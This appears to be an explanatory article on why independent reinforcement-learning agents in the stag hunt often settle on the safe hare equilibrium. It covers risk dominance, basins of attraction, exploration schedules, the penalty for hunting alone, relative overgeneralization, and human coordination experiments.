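# Coordination failure among learning agents in the stag hunt: penalties, punishment and time horizons

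## The stag hunt and the agents that learn to play it

The stag hunt is a game in which two or more players each choose between a large prize that they can win only together and a small one that each can secure alone. Game theorists treat it as a model of trust, and some philosophers as a model of how societies form. Machine-learning researchers use it to study agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents often end up taking the small prize separately, round after round, although cooperating would give each of them a larger reward and none would then have a reason to stop. The possible causes include the loss to an agent that tries for the large prize alone, the difficulty of discovering cooperation by chance, and a heavy weighting of early rewards.

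### The story and the payoffs

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality, No 2*, which describes early humans hunting a deer. Each of them sees that the hunt will succeed only if he keeps to his post. But when a hare comes within reach, he goes after it and cares little that his companions lose the deer. Rousseau blames shortsightedness, saying these people "hardly thought of the morrow".

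In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) points out that the passage leaves open what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth, and whether two of the hunters might chase the hare. He assumes that a hunter's chance of getting a hare does not depend on anyone else, and that nobody can bring down a deer alone. The story then no longer involves foresight, only a single choice under uncertainty about what the other hunter will do.

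With two hunters and two actions, four payoffs describe the whole game. The table gives what one hunter receives, with the numbers of a running example:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | *a* = 5 | *c* = −2 |
| **Take hare** | *b* = 2 | *d* = 2 |

The game is a stag hunt when *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*. In the example *b* and *d* are equal, because a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. If two hare hunters get in each other's way, *b* is a little higher than *d*, and Skyrms counts that variant as a stag hunt too. The payoff for hunting the stag alone need not be negative. Skyrms sets it at 0, with 3 for a hare and 4 for a share of the stag. Sometimes, though, the lone cooperator does lose something. In an example Skyrms takes from David Hume, two men must both row to move a boat, and a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

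A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, looks for best replies by fixing one player's choice at a time, and the same method applies here. If the partner is fixed at stag, the other hunter chooses between 5 and 2, so stag is best. If the partner is fixed at hare, the choice is between −2 and 2, so hare is best. Joint hunting and joint hare-taking are therefore both equilibria. The two mismatched outcomes are not, because the lone stag hunter would gain 4 by switching to hare and the hare hunter would gain 3 by joining the hunt. In a third equilibrium, each hunter randomises with the odds that leave the other indifferent between stag and hare. Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every player the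 highest payoff.

### Fear without greed

The better-known prisoner's dilemma uses the same four payoffs in a different order. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the stag hunt payoffs as *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. Its prisoner's dilemma swaps the values of *a* and *b*, so exploiting a cooperator yields 4 and cooperating with one yields 3.

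That exchange adds a second motive for the selfish action. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures the two motives as differences between payoffs. Greed is *b* − *a*, what a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear is *d* − *c*, what a player saves by not being the only cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive. In the running example fear is 4 and greed is −3, so a hunter who abandons a willing partner loses 3.

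The words name nothing psychological. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, say outright that they mean only the payoff differences, which is the sense that suits software. (In one passing line they list the stag hunt as the game "without Fear". By their own definitions it is the game without greed.)

Failure in this game is surprising because greed doesn't cause it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish action is the best reply to anything the partner does, so two learners that both settle on it have learned correctly, and the problem lies in the incentives. In the running example, two learners that settle on hares have also each found a best reply, but only to a partner that also hunts hares. Each earns 3 less per round than it would if both hunted stag, an outcome that both would prefer and neither would want to leave. Doubt about the partner keeps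 them from reaching it. That doubt can be reasonable, since hare is risk dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to a partner who picks at random.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning methods improve an agent's behaviour through trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually without knowing the payoff matrix in advance. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each available action in each situation. The one-shot stag hunt has only one situation, so the policy is just the probability of hunting stag.

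Many methods work through value estimates, the agent's running guesses at how much reward each action brings. The standard rule, as Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, set it out, moves the estimate by a fraction of the latest error. For a one-shot game it amounts to

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

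where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and both estimates start at 0. The agent hunts stag, the partner does not, and the reward of −2 takes the estimate for stag to −0.2. Next the agent takes a hare, and the estimate for hare rises to 0.2. If the agent now always picked the action with the higher estimate, it would take hares for ever and never learn what a joint hunt pays.

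So the agent has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that looks worse. If it tries stag on the next round and its partner also hunts stag, the reward of 5 raises its estimate for stag from −0.2 to 0.32, which puts stag ahead. Leibo and colleagues' agents acted at random with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over training, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Bergerot and colleagues instead make each action's probability proportional to exp(β × estimate). The higher β is, the more often the agent takes the action it currently rates best.

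Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The agent uses its experience to estimate which small change in them would raise its expected reward, then takes a step in that direction. Let *x* be the probability that the agent hunts stag. Against a partner who always hunts stag, its expected reward is 5*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + 3*x*, so each step raises *x*. Against a partner who always takes hares, its expected reward is 2 − 4*x*, so each step lowers *x*.

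If an action's consequences arrive later, the agent also needs a way to weigh future rewards against present ones. It multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its full value.

Delays of that kind arise once the hunt takes place in a gridworld, a small board on which agents move square by square. Cooperation then depends on an agent's whole policy, including where it goes and whom it waits for. Leibo and colleagues still derive the four payoffs by letting one cooperative and one selfish kind of policy play in every pairing and entering the long-run returns in the matrix. If *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*, the gridworld game has the incentives of a stag hunt. But the matrix leaves out some of what affects cooperation. Their apple-gathering and pack-hunting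 games both reduced to a prisoner's dilemma, yet a factor that promoted cooperation in one discouraged it in the other.

### A partner that is learning too

An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not model its partner's aims or reason about how the partner's learning might respond to its own. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality and adopted it to keep learning tractable. The approach is also practical because any method designed for a single agent will run without changes.

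According to Garrido-Merchán, treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies stay fixed, because the agent can average over their behavior and find the best reply. It is wrong once the others also learn, since their behavior then changes, and the method may no longer work.

In the running example, suppose an agent always hunts stag and its partner does so nine times in ten. The agent's average reward is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2, or 4.3. If the partner's learning then lowers its rate to five times in ten, the agent's average falls to 1.5, less than a hare is worth, although the agent's own policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this effect, non-stationarity, as the fundamental difference between learning alone and learning among others, and adds that it voids the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent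 methods. The agent's learning affects its partner in the same way, because if the agent responds to the drop by hunting stag less often, stag becomes a worse choice for the partner.

An agent's old experience also becomes outdated as its partner learns. Failed hunts recorded early in training involved a partner who was acting almost at random and may since have become reliable. The agents of Leibo and colleagues learned from a store of past steps, 100,000 by default, and the program kept discarding the oldest.

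A single controller that chose for both hunters would not have this problem. It would choose among four joint actions, with total payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 4, and any competent learner would find the one worth 10. The problem arises because two learners split the choice, and each sees only its own action.

### What "punishment" and "horizon" mean

Three different things go by the name of punishment in work on this game:

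- The environment imposes a loss on an agent that hunts stag without a partner. This is the lone-hunter penalty. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) the stag mauls the lone hunter.
- Another agent, or an authority, imposes a loss in response to what an agent did. This is a sanction.
- The training signal contains a negative reward of any kind, such as a small charge for every step an agent walks, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

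The standard example of a sanction by fellow players comes from experiments with people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* describes one in which participants could pay to punish individual free-riders from the previous round, and stable cooperation followed. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) describes a sanction from above, in which learning agents could vote by majority to establish a Hobbesian sovereign with the power to reshape their rewards.

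The lone-hunter penalty falls on the agent that tried to cooperate, while a sanction usually falls on the one that did not. A claim that "more punishment" helps or hurts cooperation is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which agent is punished.

A negative reward may have no strategic significance. Adding 2 to every payoff in the running example gives 7, 4, 0 and 4, which removes the negative number but leaves every best reply unchanged and fear still at 4. The first steps of training can differ if the agent's estimates start at zero. Leibo and colleagues and Bergerot and colleagues also follow an old convention that labels the payoff for mutual defection, *d*, "punishment", although in the running example it is the positive reward for catching a hare.

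"Horizon" is equally ambiguous, since it can refer to the discount factor, the episode length or the number of repeated meetings. The discount factor sets how much weight an agent's learning gives to later rewards. Episode length is the number of steps before the environment resets. The number of repeated meetings is how many times the same hunters face each other and can act on what happened before.

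A designer can set episode length and the discount factor γ separately. The episodes of Leibo and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, but with γ at 0.99, a reward on the last step was worth less than a twenty-thousandth of its undiscounted value at the first step. Doubling the episode length would therefore have done almost nothing to extend how far ahead the agents looked.

Repeated games are also easy to confuse with repeated rounds of training. In a repeated game, as Garrido-Merchán defines it, the players condition their choices on the history of play. Two agents that play the one-shot hunt a million times in training are still learning a one-shot game if their policies cannot refer to earlier rounds. With memory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes, a player can use its present move to reward or punish what the other did earlier.

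Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. He starts with payoffs of *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, and supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Players choose between two strategies. Foole, named after a character in Hobbes, always defects. Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Two Triggers get 2 per round, for an expected total of 5 each. When a Foole meets a Trigger, the Foole gets 3 in the first round and the Trigger gets 0. Both get 1 in each later round, so their expected totals are 4.5 and 1.5. Two Fooles expect 2.5 each. If playing Trigger corresponds to hunting stag and playing Foole to hunting hare, the payoffs are *a* = 5, *b* = 4.5, *c* = 1.5 and *d* = 2.5.

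That is a stag hunt. The 0.6 enters the calculation just as a discount factor of 0.6 would, which helps explain why people confuse the two, but here it describes how long the players are likely to keep playing each other, not how patient they are. Repetition has removed the incentive to defect against a cooperative partner, but not the risk of cooperating with one who defects, so a player who wants to be safe will still choose Foole.

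## Why learners drift to the hare: risk dominance and basins of attraction

Whether it pays to hunt stag depends on how likely the partner is to do the same. Call that probability *p*. Hunting stag then earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and taking a hare earns *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Stag is the better choice when

*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*).

The left side is what a hunter gains by joining a willing partner, times the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by hunting alone, times the chance of that. The two sides balance at the critical belief

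*p*\* = (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

In the running example, hunting stag averages 7*p* − 2, against 2 for a hare, so *p*\* is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A hunter should therefore hunt stag if its partner does so 60 per cent of the time, but take the hare if the figure is 55 per cent.

The formula depends on only two differences between payoffs: fear, *d* − *c* = 4, and the loss from abandoning a willing partner, *a* − *b* = 3. If a share of the stag were worth 6 instead of 5, *p*\* would fall to 1/2. If the payoff from hunting alone were −10 instead of −2, *p*\* would rise to 4/5. In both cases joint hunting would still be the best outcome for both hunters. A high *p*\* is also possible when all payoffs are positive. Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.5, has a *p*\* of 2/3.

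### Risk dominance without dislike of risk

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to predict which of several equilibria players will settle on. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, state it in terms of a basin of attraction. They measure the basin of stag as the highest probability of the partner taking a hare at which stag is still the best reply, which is 1 − *p*\*. Stag is risk dominant if its basin is larger than one half, and hare is risk dominant if it is smaller. In the running example the basin of stag is 3/7, so hare is risk dominant.

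Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give a more general test for games in which the players' payoffs differ. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Here that is joint hare-taking, with a product of 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 for joint hunting.

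Despite its name, risk dominance applies even to players who are indifferent to risk. Against a partner who picks at random with even odds, stag averages 1.5 and hare 2, so a player who cares only about the average takes the hare. Dislike of risk would shrink the basin of stag further, as Dal Bó and colleagues note. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so the agents it produces have no such dislike unless a designer builds it in.

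For learning agents, the benchmark of even odds fairly describes the start of training, when a policy that has learned nothing may choose its two actions about equally often. Two such agents begin on the hare's side of *p*\* in every game where hare is risk dominant.

### Two learners on either side of the threshold

Suppose two policy gradient learners play the running example. One hunts stag with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*. The first agent's expected reward changes with *x* at a rate of 7*y* − 4, which is the average advantage of stag over hare against this partner. After each round of experience, the agent adds a tenth of that advantage to *x*, keeping *x* between 0 and 1, and its partner updates *y* in the same way. The agents hold no explicit beliefs, but each responds to how often the other hunts stag because that frequency affects its rewards.

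If both agents start with a 0.55 probability of hunting stag, just below 4/7, stag averages 1.85 and hare 2, so each agent lowers that probability by 0.015. Against a partner at 0.535, stag averages only 1.745, so the next cut is larger. The table shows the path of this pair and of another that starts at 0.60.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start at 0.55** | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
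| **Start at 0.60** | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

Every update multiplies the distance from 4/7 by 1.7 until the probability reaches 0 or 1. The first pair ends up always taking hares and the second always hunting stag, though they began only five percentage points apart. Every step the first pair takes is correct given the partner's current behaviour. Someone watching the reward curve wouldn't suspect a problem either, because average reward starts at about 1.92, dips to about 1.4 and recovers to 2, slightly above where it began.

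Agents that start on opposite sides of the threshold can end up hunting either stag or hare. If they start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 of hunting stag, the first agent becomes less willing to hunt stag and the second more willing, and after two updates both probabilities are above 4/7 and rising. If they start at 0.9 and 0.2, both are below 4/7 after two updates. As long as the two agents take steps of the same size, they reach the stag if the average of their starting probabilities is above *p*\* and the hare if it is below. This happens because each update shrinks the difference between their probabilities but moves the average further from *p*\*.

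### How often a random start reaches the stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, put a ceiling on the chance of success. They assume that both agents' probabilities of hunting stag start at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Policy gradient then reaches the joint hunt with a probability of at most

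(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²), where ε = (*a* − *b*) / (*d* − *c*).

The theorem covers values of ε between 0 and 1, which are exactly the games in which hare is risk dominant.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for *p*\* by *d* − *c* gives *p*\* = 1/(1 + ε). The denominator of the bound is (1 + ε)² and the numerator is (1 + ε)² − 1, so the bound equals 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², or 1 − *p*\*². Since the starts are independent, *p*\*² is the chance that both agents start below *p*\*, in which case both end up choosing the hare. The bound is therefore the chance that at least one agent starts at or above *p*\*.

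The bound is generous because it counts every start with one agent above *p*\* and one below as a success. The averaging rule from the two-learner example gives an exact figure for learners with equal step sizes and noiseless gradients. They succeed if their starting probabilities add up to more than 2*p*\*. When *p*\* is at least one half, the probability of success is 2(1 − *p*\*)². For the running example, the bound is 67 per cent and the exact figure is 37 per cent.

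Leibo and colleagues set *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, which makes *p*\* exactly one half. Tang and colleagues use harsher games, with the same *a*, *b* and *d* but with *c* lowered to between −5 and −100.

| Payoff for hunting alone | *p*\* | Upper bound on reaching the stag | Exact chance, equal noiseless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6/7 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 21/22 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 51/52 | 4% | 0.07% |
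| −100 | 101/102 | 2% | 0.02% |

One could keep restarting the learners until a pair succeeds by chance. Tang and colleagues point out that the number of restarts needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The exact number grows faster, with 1/ε². At *c* = −100, one success takes about 5,200 attempts on average, whereas the bound alone would suggest about 50.

They also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, on all four games with ten random seeds each. The agents rarely reached the joint hunt, and they reached it less often as *c* fell. This trend agrees with the theorem, but ten runs per game are too few to test its percentages. At *c* = −100, even if the true success rate equaled the bound, all ten runs would fail more than four times in five. PPO agents also learn from noisy samples of reward,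 and their initial policies may not be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both agents start near even odds, they begin below *p*\* in all four games, and success is even less likely.

Giving the agents some memory did not help them coordinate. In a ten-round version with *c* = −50, each agent could observe what both had done in the previous round. A pair trained on the original payoffs still earned a combined score of 20, the same as if both had taken a hare in every round. Hunting the stag together in all ten rounds would have earned 80, and agents that Tang and colleagues trained on altered payoffs earned about 75.

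### Random errors in large populations

In the examples so far, the starting point permanently decides the outcome. If agents keep making random errors, however, no outcome is final, and we need to know where they spend most of their time. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied this in a finite population in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. A strategy gains or loses followers according to how well it is currently doing, and in any period some players may also switch at random, which is called mutation. Because mutations never stop, they eventually upset even a well-established equilibrium, and only a few outcomes survive as long-run equilibria.

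In the stag hunt, we can tell which outcome survives by counting errors. Suppose 70 hunters play the running example with randomly chosen partners. If everyone takes hares, stag becomes the better choice only once more than 4/7 of the population, or about 40 hunters, try it by mistake at the same time. If everyone hunts stag, about 30 simultaneous mistakes make hare the better choice. With an error probability of 0.1 per hunter, exactly 40 errors in one round are about 3.5 billion times less likely than exactly 30, so over a long enough run the population spends almost all its time taking hares. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) attributes the same prediction for two-by-two games to Young, who published it in the same year as Mailath and colleagues.

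With these numbers, thirty or more errors in one round happen about once in a trillion rounds, so a population that started out hunting stag would in practice not switch to hare. *Coalitional stochastic stability* credits Ellison with the general point that such switches can take extremely long, and adds that they can come sooner if a population can move through a series of nearby states instead of switching all at once.

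Bergin and Lipman raised a second objection, to the assumption that errors are equally common in every state. They proved that any stable state can be the one that lasts, given the right error rates. If the 70 hunters erred with probability 0.1 while taking hares but only 0.04 while hunting stag, the joint hunt would be harder to upset than hare hunting. The theory therefore needs an account of where the errors come from.

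With some learning algorithms, the error rate depends on the state. An agent that acts at random a fixed fraction of the time errs equally often in both states, as the original argument assumes. Under the exponential rule that Bergerot and colleagues use, errors become rarer as the gap between the two estimates widens. That gap is 5 − 2 = 3 when everyone hunts stag and 2 − (−2) = 4 when everyone takes hares. With β at 1, the error rate would be about 4.7 per cent in the first case and 1.8 per cent in the second, which gives the hare a further advantage.

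### How the exploration rate selects an outcome

Designers usually change the amount of exploration during training, so two learners do not have to wait for a rare coincidence. Leonardos and Piliouras analyse the effects of such changes in smooth Q-learning, a continuous version of learning from value estimates. In this model, an agent shifts its choice probabilities towards the action that currently has the higher payoff, while exploration pulls them back towards even odds. The exploration rate δ is the strength of the pull towards even odds relative to the push towards the higher payoff.

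For the running example this reduces to one line. Let *L* be the logarithm of the odds that an agent hunts stag, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and let the partner hunt stag with probability *y*. With a suitable unit of time,

rate of change of *L* = (7*y* − 4) − δ*L*.

The agents' strategies stop changing when *L* = (7*y* − 4)/δ for each agent. This point is a quantal response equilibrium, a variant of the Nash equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

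Suppose both agents are hunting stag and δ rises slowly from zero. At δ = 1 they have a resting point at which each hunts stag about 92 per cent of the time. As δ approaches 1.155, that figure falls towards 80 per cent. Beyond 1.155 this resting point no longer exists, and the pair drops to the only one left, where each hunts stag about 4 per cent of the time. Lowering δ again does not bring them back to stag. They stay on the new resting point as it shifts with δ, and when δ reaches zero and exploration stops, both always take hares.

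Leonardos and Piliouras proved that in a symmetric game of this kind where hare is risk dominant, no resting point that both agents share lies between one half and *p*\*. The resting points form two separate groups, one above *p*\* and one below one half, and only the lower group survives when exploration is high. This is why agents that move to the hare as exploration rises do not return to the stag when it falls. Leonardos and Piliouras demonstrated this with payoffs of *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1.5, which make *p*\* 0.6. The agents began close to the joint hunt, exploration rose and then fell to zero, and both ended at the hare. Enough exploration by just one of the two has the same effect.

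The more usual schedule, which starts with high exploration and reduces it, also leads to the hare, and more directly. When δ is very high, both agents choose at nearly even odds. Stag then averages 0.5 less than hare, so the agents begin to favour the hare as soon as exploration starts to fall. Leibo and colleagues' agents followed a schedule of this shape, but they explored by a different rule, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. A related problem is relative overgeneralization, in which an agent comes to prefer an action because it does well on average against partners who are still exploring.

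Exploration has no built-in bias against cooperation. Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a coordination game in which the better equilibrium was risk dominant as well, and the same burst of exploration moved agents from the worse equilibrium to the better one. The burst erases the agents' history, and they then settle wherever the payoffs lead players who start with near-even odds of choosing either action.

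### What people do

Unlike independent learners, people can see from the payoff table that both players would prefer the joint hunt, but they often fail to coordinate on it. Dal Bó and colleagues write that in the first stag hunt experiment, published by Cooper and colleagues in 1992, hare was risk dominant and players who couldn't communicate overwhelmingly chose it. This and similar results created a strong impression that risk dominance decides how people play.

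To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 Brown University students play sixteen games simultaneously in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. The payoff was always 90 points for hunting stag together and 60 for taking hares together. The payoff for taking a hare while the partner hunted stag was 25, 45, 65 or 85, and the payoff for hunting stag alone was 10, 20, 30 or 40. When *b* is 25 or 45, it is lower than *d*, contrary to the usual ordering, but the game still has both equilibria and the formula for *p*\* still holds. The students saw the actions only as "1" and "2", and one randomly chosen game counted for money, at 35 dollars per 100 points.

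The table gives the basin of stag, 1 − *p*\*, for each game, followed by the share of students who chose stag in the last round.

| | *c* = 40 | *c* = 30 | *c* = 20 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***b* = 85** | 0.20: 50% | 0.14: 21% | 0.11: 11% | 0.09: 9% |
| ***b* = 65** | 0.56: 84% | 0.45: 36% | 0.38: 20% | 0.33: 10% |
| ***b* = 45** | 0.69: 96% | 0.60: 80% | 0.53: 40% | 0.47: 19% |
| ***b* = 25** | 0.76: 97% | 0.68: 96% | 0.62: 91% | 0.57: 57% |

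Payoff dominance predicts poorly, since it favours stag in all sixteen games and a majority chose stag in only seven. Risk dominance does much better but still makes errors. Only 40 per cent chose stag in the game with a basin of 0.53, where stag was risk dominant, while half the students chose it in the game with a basin of 0.20, where hare was. Basin size predicts more than either criterion alone because it also captures differences among the eight games where stag was risk dominant. In those games, the share choosing stag ranged from 40 to 97 per cent and mostly rose with the basin. Where hare was risk dominant, basin size made little difference.

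The pattern grew stronger with experience. The overall share choosing stag fell from 61 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the last, and the modest initial differences between games widened, as they would if people were moving away from a threshold. But groups facing identical payoffs could also end with very different shares. In the game with a basin of 0.57, stag exceeded 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Basins of attraction allow for this because the payoffs set the threshold but not which side of it a group starts on.

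Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. By the eighth round, basin size had a strong effect on the choice of stag, and risk dominance had no detectable effect once they took basin size into account. In the first round, the pattern was reversed. The share choosing stag still ranged from 0 to 90 per cent among games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5.

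Dislike of risk does not explain the failures. For a second group of 70 students, each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning 35 dollars instead of earning a fixed sum, so anyone who wanted the prize had reason only to maximise their average number of points. The group's choices differed significantly from the first group's in three of the sixteen games in round one and in none by round 15. This is consistent with risk dominance, in which players avoid the stag because they doubt their partners will choose it.

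Dal Bó and colleagues found that students who played a single game throughout chose stag more often than those who played sixteen games together. In the game with *b* = 65 and *c* = 20, where *p*\* is 62 per cent, the students with sixteen games ended at 20 per cent stag, while the single-game groups reached high rates that increased with experience. Adding three more actions to the game did not remove the difference, so the number of options was probably not the cause. In the first round, the students with sixteen games were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it on the screen had large basins. So people bring in expectations from outside the game, which we can't predict from its four payoffs.

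### The strength of the incentive

Two games can have the same *p*\* and still differ in how much payoff a wrong choice loses. Doubling every payoff in the running example leaves *p*\* at 4/7, so hare remains risk dominant, but it doubles the advantage of stag over hare from 7*p* − 4 to 14*p* − 8. The policy gradient learners then take steps twice as large in the same direction. For smooth Q-learners, the exploration rate at which the joint hunt disappears doubles from about 1.155 to 2.31.

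Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck tested the effect on people in 2001, with three games that all had a *p*\* of 0.8 but gave players weaker or stronger incentives to choose the best reply. Sixty-four people played each game for 75 rounds. In the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, the share of players choosing stag in round eight was 71 per cent in the game with the weakest incentive, 55 per cent in the middle one and 31 per cent in the one with the strongest. The 71 per cent figure includes players from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. One would expect this pattern if most players think their partners less than 80 per cent likely to hunt stag, because players abandon a wrong choice faster when they lose more by it.

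As the incentive grew, however, the hare also became much the safer option. Its payoff varied with the partner's choice about two-thirds as much as the stag's did in the game with the weakest incentive, but only one-ninth as much in the game with the strongest. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated the two changes. A stronger incentive had no effect on how often people chose each action when relative riskiness stayed constant, whereas changing the relative riskiness at a constant incentive sharply raised the frequency of the risk-dominant choice. Part of the gap between Battalio and colleagues' games was also present in round one, before anyone could have learned from a mistake, when 70 per cent chose stag with the middle incentive and 53 per cent with the strongest.

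People can also learn a principle, such as "choose the action that is best for both", and carry it from one payoff table to the next. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had participants play a series of similar stag hunts and found that once a convention emerged, play converged on the payoff-dominant outcome, as it had in an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. An independent learner that starts each game with fresh estimates of the actions' values has nothing comparable to carry over.

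## The penalty for hunting alone

Two agents that always hunt stag together never incur the lone-hunter penalty, and neither do two that always take hares. Making *c* more negative therefore does not change either equilibrium or its payoffs. Yet the agents that Tang and colleagues trained reached the stag-hunting equilibrium less often as *c* fell. The penalty affects learning before the agents reach an equilibrium, while they still choose partly at random and often hunt alone.

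### How early failures lower the estimate

The value learner in the running example again starts with both estimates at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its partner has learned nothing yet and picks each action half the time. Suppose the agent tries each action four times and the partner joins every second hunt.

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward from stag** | −2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
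| **Estimate for stag** | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| **Estimate for hare** | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Half the hunts succeeded, but the agent's estimate for stag is still lower than its estimate for hare. With many more tries, the estimates would hover around 1.5 for stag and 2 for hare, which are the correct averages against this partner. The agent keeps only one estimate for stag, so it combines joint hunts worth 5 with lone hunts worth −2.

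From here on the agent mostly takes hares, so it learns little more about stag. If it stopped exploring altogether, its estimate for stag would stay at 0.58 even if the partner became perfectly reliable. If it picks at random in a tenth of rounds, it hunts stag in one round in 20. A partner that has learned the same thing also hunts stag in one round in 20, so the two hunt together in only one round in 400. Nineteen out of 20 of the agent's hunts then fail, the average reward from stag is −1.65, and the estimate falls towards that figure. This lower estimate is accurate too, because the partner has mostly given up hunting stag for the same reason the agent has.

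A single large penalty can also outweigh a long record of success. In the harshest game of Tang and colleagues, *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *d* = 1 and *c* = −100. Suppose an agent has hunted with a reliable partner for so long that its estimate for stag is 4. One lone hunt lowers the estimate to −6.4. The agent would then need 23 joint hunts in a row to bring it back above 3, the value of a hare while the partner hunts stag. Because the agent now prefers hares, it hunts stag in only one round in 20. The 23 hunts would therefore take about 460 rounds, and the partner would have to join every hunt.

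### Exploration after success

Even a pair that has learned to hunt together can stop doing so if both agents keep exploring. Suppose the partner hunts stag except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it picks stag or hare with equal probability. With the payoffs just given, hunting stag averages 4 − 52ε and hunting hare averages 3 − ε. Hare is therefore the better reply if ε is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent of rounds.

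If the partner picks at random in 10 per cent of rounds, the minimum that Leibo and colleagues used, stag averages −1.2 in this game and hare 2.9. With the other payoffs unchanged, *c* would have to be above −18 for stag to remain the best reply. In general, stag is the best reply only while ε is less than 2(1 − *p*\*). In the running example, where the penalty is much milder, this holds even if the partner picks at random in up to 86 per cent of rounds.

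Letting exploration fall to zero removes this problem, but usually too late, because both agents stop hunting long before ε drops below 2 per cent.

### When both agents want the same thing

Coordination can fail without selfishness. Selfishness could seem to be the cause in the two-action stag hunt, where the hare hunter escapes a loss that its partner suffers. But in cooperative games all agents receive the same reward, and they can still settle on a poor outcome through relative overgeneralization, because the action that does best on average against exploring partners need not be part of the best joint choice.

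Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, credit the concept to Wiegand's work of 2004 and illustrate it with a game that has no negative rewards at all:

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The best joint choice is for both agents to pick A. But against a partner who picks at random, A averages 3.3, B 3.7 and C 4.3, so agents that judge actions by their average reward tend to settle on C. An agent that judged each action by the highest reward it had ever produced would pick A.

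A penalty makes the gap between the average and the best much wider. The standard examples come from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. In their climbing game, both agents receive the reward in the table:

| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent: 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
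| **First agent: 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Action 3 has the best average reward for both agents against a random partner, so they almost always begin by choosing it and earning 5. The first agent then discovers that action 2 raises the reward to 6 as long as the second stays at 3. The second then finds that moving to 2 as well raises it to 7. They stop there because reaching 11 would require both to switch to action 1 at the same time, and if only one switches, both receive −30.

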